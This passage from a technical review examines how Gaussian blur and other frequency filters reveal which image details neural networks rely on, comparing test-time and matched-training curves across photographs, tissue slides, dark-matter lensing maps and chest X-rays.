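| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
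|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, no blur | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, σ = 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

Blurring raised OpenCLIP's error consistency with humans from 0.28 to 0.37, well above Imagen's 0.31. Shrinking the images to Imagen's input size and enlarging them again raised it to 0.35. Imagen's human-like errors therefore don't require an explanation based on image generation.

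Shape bias kept rising as the blur widened. Error consistency peaked at a σ of about 2.5 pixels and then declined. This is presumably because wider blurs remove detail that people still use, so the model fails on pictures that people find easy. Nearly all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tried showed the same pattern. For example, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 at σ = 3 without retraining.

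They also trained a filter to maximise error consistency, letting it weaken any combination of frequencies. The result was again a low-pass filter, with an error consistency only 0.01 higher than the Gaussian blur's. Even this small advantage may be due to overfitting, because the filter had 12,544 adjustable values, more than there were images, and they tuned and tested it on the same images. They attribute the effect to the human eye and early visual system, which also weaken fine detail when a picture appears briefly. A Gaussian of about 2.5 pixels fits measurements of human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds, and using those measurements as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365.

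Part of the improvement could come from accuracy, because the blur lowered the model's accuracy to exactly the human level. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a difference in accuracy between two classifiers limits how high their error consistency can be. If one classifier makes no errors, error consistency is zero however well the other performs. When the accuracies are equal, error consistency can be read as the share of answers that one classifier would have copied from the other, with the rest given independently.

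For overall accuracies of 78% and 72%, the highest possible score is about 0.84, so the difference in accuracy alone cannot explain the unblurred model's score of 0.28. But the benchmark averages over many distortions, and the difference may be much larger for some of them. Klein and colleagues also find that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 images, a 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, and many published differences between models are not statistically significant. The increase of 0.09 from blurring, which appeared across distortions and in almost all models, is much better evidence than the 0.01 advantage of the learned filter.

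The rise in shape bias shows only that OpenCLIP can use shape when texture is missing. Blur weakened the texture and left the model little but shape to use, as in the earlier example of a classifier that switches from a cat's fur to its outline. This doesn't mean that the model relies on shape when images are sharp, and in the unblurred test, 40% of its shape-or-texture answers followed texture.

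Error consistency provides some evidence about how the model classified the unblurred images. A blur of 2.5 pixels mostly removes detail finer than about 17 cycles per image. Removing that detail changed which pictures the model got wrong, so it must have affected some of the model's answers before the blur. If the blur had only disrupted the model, there would be little reason for its errors to become more like people's.

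The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because blur can make a noisy picture easier to classify by smoothing away some of the noise, while making other pictures harder to classify. The six-point drop is the net result of these two effects, and a test on ordinary photographs could give a different curve.

### Missing detail or unfamiliar images

The main objection to test-time blur is that accuracy can fall even when the blurred image still contains the information the network needs. Suppose a network recognises bottles by their outline. Blur leaves the outline in place but turns its abrupt edge into a gradual change of brightness. If the network's filters respond only to abrupt edges, even a narrow blur lowers accuracy, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network used the texture of the glass. The blur width at which accuracy falls would instead reflect how sharp the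 edges were in the training images.

This problem is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the test images and those the network was trained on. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) showed this with frequency filters that left pictures recognisable to people. Networks trained on unfiltered pictures lost 7 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on filtered pictures of house numbers and more than 18 on filtered pictures of animals and vehicles. Making the networks deeper did not reduce these losses.

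Blur can have a much larger effect. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained without blurred images classified only about 20% of images correctly at σ = 2. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy at the same blur width above 80%, so the blurred images still contained enough information to classify most of them.

That result does not prove that unfamiliarity caused the original failure. The first network may have depended on fine detail while the second learned to use coarser features, as in the earlier example of the two bird classifiers.

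*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that accuracy under various distortions can be predicted from how far they move a model's internal representation of an image. But both a missing feature and an unfamiliar image could cause such a movement, so measuring how far blur moves the representation does not show which one lowered the accuracy.

One possible control is a distortion that is equally unfamiliar but leaves fine detail intact. If blur lowers accuracy more, the loss of detail is a more likely cause. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) reports this pattern for two vision-language models, which were more sensitive to blur than to image compression or covering parts of the picture. Deciding when two distortions are equally severe is difficult because blur width and compression setting have no common unit.

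### How network design changes the curve

Another way to study the objection is to change how a network processes blurred images while keeping its training images the same. Shaska did this with networks that first measure how brightness changes around each point. At 12 levels of smoothing, they calculate the slope of the brightness, its curvature (how quickly the slope changes) and a third-order term (how quickly the curvature changes).

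Doubling the size of a digit halves its slopes and reduces its curvatures to a quarter and its third-order terms to an eighth. The usual correction, scale normalisation, multiplies the slope by the smoothing width t, the curvature by t² and the third-order term by t³. This works for sharp images. But if an image is already blurred by a width σ, its total smoothing is √(t² + σ²), and the network still multiplies by powers of t because it has no information about σ.

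The error can be large. At the finest level t is about 0.71 pixels, so a blur of 2 pixels makes the total smoothing 2.12 pixels, three times the value used in the correction. The slopes are then a third of what they would be for a sharp digit smoothed by 2.12 pixels, the curvatures a ninth and the third-order terms a twenty-seventh. As a result, later layers receive combinations of values that sharp digits do not produce.

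Shaska's graded network calculates the correction from the measurements themselves:

ρ = √(|slope|² + |curvature| + |third-order term|^(2/3))

The network divides the slope by ρ, the curvature by ρ² and the third-order term by ρ³. If these measurements shrink by factors of 3, 9 and 27, every term under the square root in ρ shrinks by a factor of 9, so ρ shrinks by a factor of 3 and the errors cancel. Later layers then receive the values that a sharp digit would produce at a coarser level of smoothing, which are much closer to their training inputs. Blurring still affects the network because it removes fine detail.

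Shaska compared this network with an ordinary convolutional network of similar size and with two near-copies that had the same layers and 21,950 adjustable parameters. One near-copy used scale normalisation, and the other divided all the measurements by a single overall length. Shaska trained the networks on 10,000 sharp handwritten digits and tested them on 5,000 others. The figures are averages over three training samples, except those for the convolutional network, which come from one.

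| Blur width σ (pixels) | Graded | Scale-normalised | Single length | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 88.4% |
| 1.5 | 93.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 66.2% | 76.0% | 60.1% |

The scale-normalised network was slightly more accurate than the graded network on sharp digits but 22 percentage points less accurate at σ = 2. At that blur width, with one of the three training samples, the graded network correctly classified 1,155 test digits that the scale-normalised network got wrong, while the reverse was true of 150. The other two samples gave similar counts.

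Neither network's accuracy fell halfway to chance within the tested range, so comparing them requires a stricter threshold, such as the blur width at which a network keeps 90% of its original accuracy above chance. By linear interpolation, this width is about 1.4 pixels for the scale-normalised network and slightly more than 2 pixels for the graded one. If we read these widths as feature sizes, they correspond to patterns with periods of about 7.6 pixels and more than 10.7 pixels, even though the two networks learned from the same digits and differ only in how they normalise their measurements.

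The networks might still have learned different features, but Shaska's internal measurements make unfamiliar inputs the more likely explanation. Shaska compared the values passed to later layers for blurred digits with those for sharp digits at the matching level of smoothing. At blur widths of 0.5 and 1 pixel, the values differed by 2 to 24% with scale normalisation and by at most 1.3% with the graded correction.

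Lower contrast does not explain the gap either. Shaska stretched the brightness of each blurred digit back to the full range, typically by a factor of about 1.7 at σ = 2. Without this step, one graded network still reached 88.5% at σ = 2, while its scale-normalised counterpart reached 64.7%.

Another test supports measuring blur relative to the object's size. On half-size digits with a 1-pixel blur, the graded network reached 86.3% and the scale-normalised one 62.6%, close to their results on full-size digits with a 2-pixel blur.

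The effect was smaller in a deeper network. Shaska rebuilt a six-layer network designed by Lindeberg and applied the graded correction only to its first layer, which raised accuracy at σ = 2 from 91.5% to 95.1%. This network's later layers smooth the image further, which already makes up for part of the problem.

These experiments used only centred digits on an empty background, and Shaska trained each version of the deeper network just once. The size of the effect in photographs is unknown. The experiments still show that a network's design can substantially change the threshold width, even when the training images stay the same.

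### Comparing people, models and classes

Training methods can also change the result when the architecture stays the same. Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 classes, using a bilateral filter, which suppresses texture but preserves edges. People kept 98% of their original accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with a basic method kept 80%, and the same architecture trained with a modern method kept 87%. A CLIP model, trained on images with captions, kept 95%. These figures are for a single strength of this filter, which spares the outlines that Gaussian blur would soften, so they cannot be read as points on a curve of accuracy against Gaussian blur. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which may make the networks seem more robust than they would on a random sample.

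Older comparisons found a clearer human advantage under low-pass filtering. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) collected 82,880 human responses to distorted images and compared them with those of three networks. People were much more accurate on low-pass images, but that result doesn't describe all current models. On the later model-vs-human benchmark, unblurred OpenCLIP was right 78% of the time and people 72%, although this average covers many distortions besides blur.

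An observer's eyes also blur the picture before the brain processes it, so a human or animal curve includes the effect of the eye as well as the experimenter's blur. A fair comparison with a network has to allow for this. When Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) compared rats with the network VGG-16 in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, they searched for the combination of blur and noise that best reproduced rats' measured ability to see stripes, and applied it to the network's images.

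The 2018 study also found that as the images became harder to recognise, people continued to spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 classes, but the networks' answers were increasingly concentrated in a few. Under strong noise, one network labelled almost everything "bottle". As explained earlier, this kind of preference for a few labels can distort class-by-class curves.

Recent blur studies rarely report results for each class. Wolff and colleagues break down their results by type of distortion, while Kagiyama and colleagues and Shaska report averages over all classes. Burgert and colleagues examined individual ImageNet classes and found the same general pattern as in the average, though they used their own set of filters. Their finding doesn't rule out differences in threshold width like those described earlier for Maltese dogs and steel arch bridges, because a class can follow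 the general pattern and still fail at a narrower blur.

*Robust Onion* (2026), a study of models that locate objects in pictures, presents differences between classes in a useful way, by plotting each class's robustness together with the average size of its objects and the number of examples. The distortions were not Gaussian blurs, but the same kind of plot could show whether classes with larger objects have wider blur thresholds. Each class would need enough examples for a reliable curve, and some classes in *Robust Onion* have too few, with little more than 10 objects.

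## Training networks on blurred images

When a network trained on sharp images fails on blurred ones, an obvious check is to train another network on blurred images and see whether it fails too. Matched training repeats this check at a series of blur widths, testing each network at the width it was trained on. The results form a matched curve, which can be compared with the test-time curve. Both curves start at the same point, because at σ = 0 each describes a network trained and tested on sharp images. The matched curve takes far more computing time because each point requires a separately trained network.

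### What the two curves measure

Let A be the accuracy on sharp images, T(σ) the test-time accuracy at blur width σ and M(σ) the matched accuracy. The accuracy that the sharp-trained network loses then splits into two parts:

A − T(σ) = [A − M(σ)] + [M(σ) − T(σ)]

The first bracket is the loss that remains after retraining, and it estimates how much useful information the blur removed. The second bracket is the gap between the two curves. Missing information can't explain this gap, because the matched network is more accurate on the same blurred images. If blur lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 40% and matched training brings it back to 80%, lost information accounts for at most 10 of the 50 lost points.

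The first bracket is an upper limit because training can go badly. Availability at σ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier for images with that blur, so a real network's accuracy is only a lower bound on it. The best possible accuracy can never rise with σ, because images blurred at σ = 3 can be blurred by another 4 pixels and given to the best classifier for σ = 5. This gives two checks on a matched curve. The curve should not rise with σ, and no network trained at a different width should beat the matched network on images blurred at the matched network's width. If one does, the matched network fell short of the best possible accuracy, and the higher score is the better estimate of availability.

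Even the best matched score may partly reflect faint traces of fine detail that the network has learned to amplify, unless the experimenter adds noise after blurring.

The gap between the curves can come from unfamiliarity with blurred images or from a change of features, and the curves are the same in both cases. The two bird classifiers described earlier are an example of a change of features.

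| Test-time accuracy | Matched accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The remaining detail is enough for both networks |
| Low | High | The information is there, but the sharp-trained network does not use it or cannot handle its blurred form |
| Low | Low | The blur removed the information, or training failed |
| High | Low | Training failed, since the sharp-trained network shows that the information is there |

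The matched curve alone can't show what a sharp-trained network uses, because only its starting point measures that network. The earlier classifier gives a cat's fur a weight of 9 and its outline a weight of 1. A second classifier with those weights reversed would also label sharp, ordinary cats and dogs perfectly. At σ = 4 the fur is practically gone, so a matched network has to learn the outline. Its accuracy is the same whichever classifier the experimenter is studying, so the matched curve can't distinguish the two. A picture with a cat's fur and a dog's outline could, because the first classifier would label it a cat and the second a dog.

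### How much retraining recovers on photographs

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) gave an early demonstration in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. To imitate a camera out of focus, they replaced each pixel with the average of a disc around it. A disc of radius r has a standard deviation of r/2 in each direction, so their largest disc, with a radius of 8 pixels, should have much the same effect as a Gaussian with σ = 4. The network trained on sharp images did score similarly on both, with 61.0% for the disc and 62.4% for the Gaussian. They blurred the images at 384 pixels on the shorter side and then shrank them to 256, which makes the effective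 σ about 2.7 pixels.

They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training from the existing weights for three passes through the training images. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on different mixtures of images.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Tested on sharp images | Tested at radius 4 | Tested at radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.9% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Sharp and radius 4 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 66.9% |
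| Sharp and radii 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 90.6% | 89.4% | 87.0% |
| Radius 8 only | 16.1% | 67.0% | 88.4% |

The widest blur lowered the original network's accuracy by about 30 points. Fine-tuning on images with the same blur recovered 27.5 of them, so lost information accounts for at most 2.5 points of the drop. A single network fine-tuned on a mixture of blurs did almost as well as the one fine-tuned on the matching blur, and its accuracy on sharp images hardly changed.

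The 16.1% in the last row is the clearest evidence that unfamiliarity alone can ruin a network's accuracy. A sharp photograph contains all the information in its blurred copy, because the copy is made from it. Yet the network fine-tuned only on blurred images scored 72 points lower on sharp images than on blurred ones. It had started from weights that scored 90.9% on sharp images, so three passes through blurred ones overwrote most of that ability.

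The original network's accuracy on blurred photographs also depended on image size. At radius 8, it dropped from 61.0% to 22.5% when Vasiljevic and colleagues enlarged the photographs to 512 pixels instead of shrinking them to 256. Enlarging a picture removes no information, and the two sizes gave nearly the same accuracy on sharp photographs, but the larger size makes every blurred edge twice as wide in pixels. After fine-tuning at each size, the gap shrank, with accuracy of 87.0% at 256 pixels and 81.5% at 512. A threshold width measured on the original network would therefore have depended heavily on an enlargement that didn't change the photographs' content.

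They also tried deblurring the images instead of changing the network. On a subset of the photographs, a deblurring program that had the exact blur kernel raised the accuracy of the unchanged, sharp-trained network from 61.6% to 87.0%, close to the matched network's 88.3% on the same subset. This is good evidence that the blurred images still held most of the information. It also weakens the conclusion that coarse detail is enough to recognise the objects, because the matched network could have learned to use the same faint traces of fine detail that the program used to restore the images.

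How much useful information a blur removes depends on the task. Vasiljevic and colleagues repeated the experiment with segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. It fell from 70.0% on sharp images to 23.1% at radius 8, and fine-tuning on a mixture of sharp and blurred images raised it only to 43.0%. This recovered about 42% of the loss, compared with 87% for the same mixture in classification. A dog can still be recognized in a blurred image, but its exact border is uncertain. Part of the difference may also come from the training data, because the original segmentation network had learned from two collections of images and the fine-tuning used only one of them.

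### What networks learn from blurred images

If the matched network used the same features as the sharp-trained one, its curve would be a fair guide to feature use after all. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, compared the features directly. They trained AlexNet, a small convolutional network, from scratch on about 40,000 photographs in 16 classes, with eight random starts for each way of training. One version was trained only on sharp images, another only on images blurred at σ = 4 in a 224-pixel frame, and a third on an equal mix of the two. A fourth began with images blurred at σ = 4 and moved to sharp images in steps.

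The sharp-trained network's accuracy dropped steeply under strong blur. The network trained only at σ = 4 did well at that and similar blur widths but poorly at others. Mixed training gave high accuracy over a wide range of blur, close to that of people who classified the same pictures online. The network that moved from blurred to sharp images was barely more tolerant of blur than the sharp-trained one, perhaps because it lost what it had learned from blurred images during the last 20 of its 60 training passes, which used only sharp images.

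Yoshihara and colleagues compared features by correlating each layer's response to a sharp picture with its response to the blurred copy. In the first layer the correlation was 0.76 for the sharp-trained network and 0.84 for the mixed one. It fell steadily through the following convolutional layers in the sharp-trained network but stayed high in the mixed one. The sharp-trained network evidently built features from fine detail that the blurred copy lacked, while mixed training favoured features present in both versions. At least part of the gap between the curves in this experiment therefore reflects a change of features, so the blur-tolerant network is a poor guide to which features the sharp-trained one uses.

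They also tested whether tolerance to blur carries over to new classes. They trained a network on sharp images of all 16 classes and blurred images of all but one. It then classified 19% of the left-out class's blurred images correctly, compared with 78% for the other classes and about 6% expected by chance. When they left out the blurred images of eight classes, accuracy on those classes was 5%. If the network had learned a general correction for blur, it should have done much better on the left-out classes. But it may have learned to treat blur as evidence against those eight classes, because every blurred image in its training set belonged to one of the other eight. Accuracy slightly below chance fits this explanation.

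Tolerance to blur did not make the networks much better at using global shape. Mixed training raised shape bias only slightly, leaving it well below the human level. Yoshihara and colleagues also divided pictures into square tiles and greyed out alternate ones, which interrupts an object's local detail but leaves its overall arrangement visible. People still recognise objects well in such pictures, but networks trained on blurred images did no better on them than the network trained on sharp images. The networks apparently learned coarser local features that survive blur, rather than learning to recognise objects by their overall form. Deeper networks and a version with 1,000 classes gave similar results, although their tolerance was more narrowly centred on the blur width used in training.

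Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, obtained much stronger shape bias, though mostly from factors other than blur. They trained networks on images passed through a simulation of human vision from birth to age 25, in which sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity all improve with age, and tested them only on sharp images. With all three changes, a standard ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 0.85, compared with 0.34 after ordinary training. Adults score about 0.96.

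Training networks with blur alone raised their shape bias only to 0.41, and adding the colour change raised it to 0.44. The contrast change alone raised it to 0.73. These figures come from one training run each, but the difference is large. The contrast change suppresses an image's weaker frequency components, whether fine or coarse. In the examples the paper analyses, strong components mostly carry the structure of objects and weak ones mostly carry texture. Blur removes detail according to its size, so it separates structure from texture less effectively. A network trained on blurred images is therefore not a "shape network", and its accuracy doesn't measure how much shape information the images contain.

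### Blur as a training curriculum

Some researchers use blur as a training curriculum, starting with heavily blurred images and gradually sharpening them. The idea comes from infant vision, which is blurry at first. In 2018 Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that this early blur helps people learn to recognise whole faces, which would explain why children who get clear sight only after a late cataract operation can struggle to do so.

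Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated those simulations and reached the opposite conclusion. A network that saw blurred faces first and sharp ones later tolerated a wider range of blur than one trained only on sharp faces, but a network that saw both kinds mixed throughout did better still. They then trained two networks identically for 500 passes through mixed images, but first trained one of them for 250 passes on faces blurred at σ = 4. The network with the extra training was less accurate at every blur width. They argue that the blurred images had moved its weights to a poor starting point that later training did not escape.

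Blur can also help a network learn. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, trained a ResNet-50 on everyday object categories and gradually reduced the blur from σ = 5 over the first 50 passes through the training data. This network learned the categories better than one trained on sharp images throughout, but only when the images were grey rather than colour. Katzhendler and Weinshall used faces, a different network and an abrupt change in blur, so it is hard to say which difference between the studies matters.

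Networks that finish training on the same images can differ in accuracy because of the images they were trained on earlier. The order of the images can also affect which features a network uses. When Lu, Thorat and colleagues presented their simulated ages in random order, the network relied less on shape than one trained on them in sequence. Fine-tuning a network trained on sharp images at each blur width may therefore give a different matched curve from training every network from scratch. Trying both and keeping the higher score at each width gives a safer estimate of availability.

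### Tissue slides

Xiang, Liu and Rantalainen (2025), in *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology prediction*, trained networks at ten blur widths to tell low-grade (grade 1) from high-grade (grade 3) breast tumours on microscope slides from 916 patients. They tested each network at 15 blur widths and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen grade 3 slide above a randomly chosen grade 1 slide. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The input images were square tiles 598 pixels (271 micrometres) wide, so one pixel covers about 0.45 micrometres of tissue.

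The results of such an experiment form a grid, with training blur widths along one side and test blur widths along the other. The row for the network trained on sharp images is the test-time curve, and the diagonal is the matched curve. The table shows the results on sharp tiles for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and the test widths at which each version outperformed all the others. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step.

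| Training width σ (pixels) | AUC on sharp tiles | Learning rate | Best version at test widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.887 | 10⁻⁵ | Below 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.864 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.776 | 10⁻⁶ | None |
| 2 | 0.750 | 10⁻⁶ | None |
| 3 | 0.715 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.682 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 to 5 |
| 5 | 0.610 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 and above |
| 6 | 0.508 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | None |
| 7 | 0.581 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | None |
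| 8 | 0.544 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | None |
| 9 | 0.496 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | None |

Every network in the AUC column was tested on the same sharp tiles, with all their detail intact, so the column is not a degradation curve. The network trained at σ = 3 scored 0.715 because it had learned to classify blurred tissue, and its score doesn't measure how much information remains at σ = 3.

The last column shows that the matched curve underestimates availability here. Of the ten networks trained on blurred tiles, only those trained at 3, 4 and 5 pixels performed best at their own blur width. On tiles blurred at 9 pixels, the network trained at 5 beat the one trained at 9, so those tiles contained information that the network trained at 9 had not learned to use. The learning rates may be partly responsible. Xiang and colleagues tuned the rate for each network, and the rate for those trained on heavily blurred tiles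 was about 33 times lower than for the one trained on sharp tiles. Two of the three largest drops in the AUC column occur where the rate changes.

To get the best result at every blur width, one system measures the sharpness of each tile and passes the tile to the network trained for that level of blur. On slides with a random blur on every tile, its scores come close to those of networks tested at the blur level they were trained on.

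| Network and blur width | Trained on sharp tiles | Trained near the test width |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention, σ from 1.5 to 5 | 0.702 | 0.868 |
| UNI with attention, σ from 1.5 to 5 | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| UNI with attention, σ from 5 to 10 | 0.577 | 0.879 |

Attention here is a small module that learns how much weight to give each tile when combining them into a prediction for the slide. UNI is the large pathology model mentioned earlier.

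A blur with σ between 1.5 and 5 pixels halves the contrast of patterns with periods between about 4 and 12 micrometres. UNI still scored 0.950 with this blur, practically the same as its highest score in any test, 0.952. With σ between 5 and 10 pixels, the corresponding periods are 12 to 24 micrometres, and the score dropped to 0.879. The first detail whose removal clearly lowered the score therefore had light and dark patches roughly 6 to 12 micrometres wide, about the size of a tumour cell's nucleus. Finer detail may be just as informative, because matched training at these blur widths shows only that the network can predict tumour grade without it.

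The two networks trained on sharp images would have led to different estimates of the scale, even though both were used on the same tissue for the same purpose. The ResNet-18 had already lost about half its advantage over guessing in the lower range of blur, while UNI lost most of its advantage only in the upper range.

UNI's recovery also helps to explain the gap between the curves. Xiang and colleagues retrained only the small module that takes UNI's output as input, and this raised the AUC under heavy blur from 0.577 to 0.879. UNI's features must therefore still have contained information about tumour grade that the module trained on sharp tiles could not use. Retraining UNI itself might have raised the AUC further.

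Most tissue structures are unrecognisable by eye at blur widths of 5 pixels or more, so an AUC of 0.879 is surprisingly high. Pooling probably helps. A sample of 50 slides averaged about 1,260 tiles per slide, and weak signals from that many tiles can add up to a reliable result. A matched result for whole slides may therefore be a poor guide to how well anyone could grade a single blurred tile.

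### Maps of dark matter

Nobody can calculate how much information a photograph or tissue slide contains. Cosmologists come closer with their maps of matter in the universe. Matter between us and distant galaxies bends their light and slightly distorts their apparent shapes, an effect called weak gravitational lensing. Astronomers use these distortions to map all the matter along the line of sight, most of it dark matter. The statistics of a map depend on how much matter the universe contains and how strongly it clumps.

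The standard way to summarise such a map is the power spectrum. It treats the map as a sum of striped patterns, squares the amplitude of each one and averages over all patterns with the same spatial frequency:

P(f) = average of |a|² over all patterns with frequency f

Here a is the amplitude of one pattern. The power spectrum shows how much contrast the map has at each scale. It leaves out the patterns' relative positions, which determine whether the contrast forms compact clumps or spreads evenly across the map. Two maps can therefore look quite different and have the same power spectrum. For a Gaussian random field, a kind of map in which the patterns' positions are random, the power spectrum contains all the information. Gravity pulls real matter into clumps, so lensing maps contain information that the power spectrum leaves out.

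Gupta, Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Gaussian information from weak lensing data via deep learning*, tested how much of this extra information a network could extract and whether it lay in the finest detail. They simulated maps for 96 combinations of matter density and clumpiness and trained a convolutional network to estimate both, training a new one for each smoothing width. They measured precision by the area of the region of values that remained plausible, where a smaller area means a more precise estimate. As a second comparison, they counted the peaks in each map by height. The table shows how much larger the area was with each simpler method than with the network.

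| Smoothing width (arcminutes) | Power spectrum | Peak counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree and covers about five pixels of these maps. After smoothing by 1 arcminute, the network's region was still 5.6 times smaller than the power spectrum's, so its extra information was not confined to the smallest scales. Fine detail had contributed something, since all three methods became less precise after smoothing. The ratio stayed about the same because the network and the power spectrum lost precision at a similar rate, while peak counts lost precision faster.

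The first attempt to train the network on smoothed maps failed. Gupta and colleagues then started with a smoothing width of 0.2 arcminutes and, each time training settled, widened the kernel by 0.05 arcminutes and trained again, until they reached 1 arcminute. If they had stopped after the first attempt, their matched curve would have collapsed at 1 arcminute, and they could easily have concluded that smoothing had erased the information. Training may also have failed for the tissue networks at the widest blurs.

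The gradual method has its own drawback. Because these maps contained no noise, a network trained as the blur increases has a good opportunity to learn to amplify the fine detail that remains.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a test with a known right answer, training the network on Gaussian random fields with the same power spectra as their maps. No method can beat the power spectrum on such fields, and the network's region was 2.6 times larger than the power spectrum's. This rules out the possibility that the network's advantage on the lensing maps was an artefact. It also shows that a network can train without obvious trouble and still miss much of the available information. Researchers can rarely check for this with photographs.

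Real lensing maps are noisy because galaxies have irregular shapes, which astronomers can't tell apart from the lensing distortion in any single galaxy. Lu, Haiman and Li (2023), in *Cosmological constraints from HSC survey first-year data using deep learning*, included this noise in simulations of a survey by the Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. They trained a separate network at each of four smoothing widths. Each error in the table is the width of the interval that has a 68% probability of containing the true value.

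| Smoothing width σ (arcminutes) | Half-amplitude period (arcminutes) | Error in matter density | Error in combined density and clumpiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43 | 0.0918 | 0.0389 |
| 4 | 21 | 0.0767 | 0.0355 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.0696 | 0.0338 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0696 | 0.0338 |

Reducing the smoothing from 8 to 4 arcminutes lowered the error in matter density by 16%, and going from 4 to 2 lowered it by another 9%. Both improvements are larger than the roughly 3% differences between networks of various sizes at the same smoothing width. Going from 2 to 1 arcminute changed nothing. The useful detail in these maps therefore appears to have periods longer than roughly 11 arcminutes. According to the paper, this is because noise from galaxy shapes overwhelms the signal at finer scales. Poor training is a less likely reason, because this network matched the power spectrum almost exactly on maps with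 randomised pattern positions, where the network of Gupta and colleagues had fallen short.

This limit depends on both the survey and the matter in the sky. A survey that measured more galaxies per patch of sky would have less noise, which would make finer detail useful.

The matched results also come from simulated maps, and a network can only learn what is informative in the images it trains on. At a smoothing of 1 arcminute, the real maps had consistently fewer very high peaks than the simulated ones, probably because the simulations did not model how galaxies cluster. At 2 arcminutes, any such difference was much less significant. A network trained on the finer maps could have relied on those peaks and given wrong answers about the real universe. Lu, Haiman and Li therefore smoothed the maps at 4 arcminutes for their main analysis and accepted slightly larger errors.

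## Removing fine, coarse or intermediate detail in turn

Blurring removes the finest detail first. If a network still classifies well at σ = 8, the remaining coarse detail is enough for it. This doesn't show whether the network needs the coarse detail, because every image in the series still contains it. Testing that requires removing the coarse detail and keeping the fine.

### Filters for each range of detail

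A high-pass filter removes coarse detail. The simplest way to make one is to subtract a blurred copy of an image from the original. Blur multiplies a pattern of frequency f by exp(−2π²σ²f²), so the subtraction multiplies it by

1 − exp(−2π²σ²f²)

Removing coarse detail leaves fine patterns almost unchanged and eliminates the coarsest ones. It also removes the average brightness, so the experimenter has to add a uniform grey before saving the result as an ordinary picture.

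A band-pass filter keeps one intermediate range. Subtracting a wide blur (σ₂) from a narrow one (σ₁) gives a filter that multiplies each pattern by

exp(−2π²σ₁²f²) − exp(−2π²σ₂²f²)

With widths of 2 and 4 pixels in a 224-pixel image, this filter responds most strongly at about 17 cycles per image, where it keeps 47% of the contrast. Its response is at least half that peak from 8 to 30 cycles per image. That range covers nearly two octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), which is too wide to separate neighbouring scales. Ideal filters, which have sharp cutoffs, can isolate narrower bands but may cause ringing.

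A notch filter removes one range of detail and keeps everything else, so it tests whether that range is necessary. A band-pass filter, which keeps only one range, tests whether that range is sufficient. A classifier that can rely on either fur or outline alone, like the one described earlier, can pass both a low-pass and a high-pass test.

High-pass images can still show large shapes. A black cat on a white wall becomes a thin line around a grey interior. The line is fine detail, but it still traces the shape of the whole cat. A network that does well on high-pass images might therefore use small textures or the large-scale arrangement of fine edges. Giving the network only small pieces of the image can help show which it uses.

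### Predicting race from chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, used such filters to study networks trained on chest X-rays. The networks could predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believe that people can't do this. Self-reported race is a social category and a poor guide to genetic ancestry, so it was unclear which features the networks were using.

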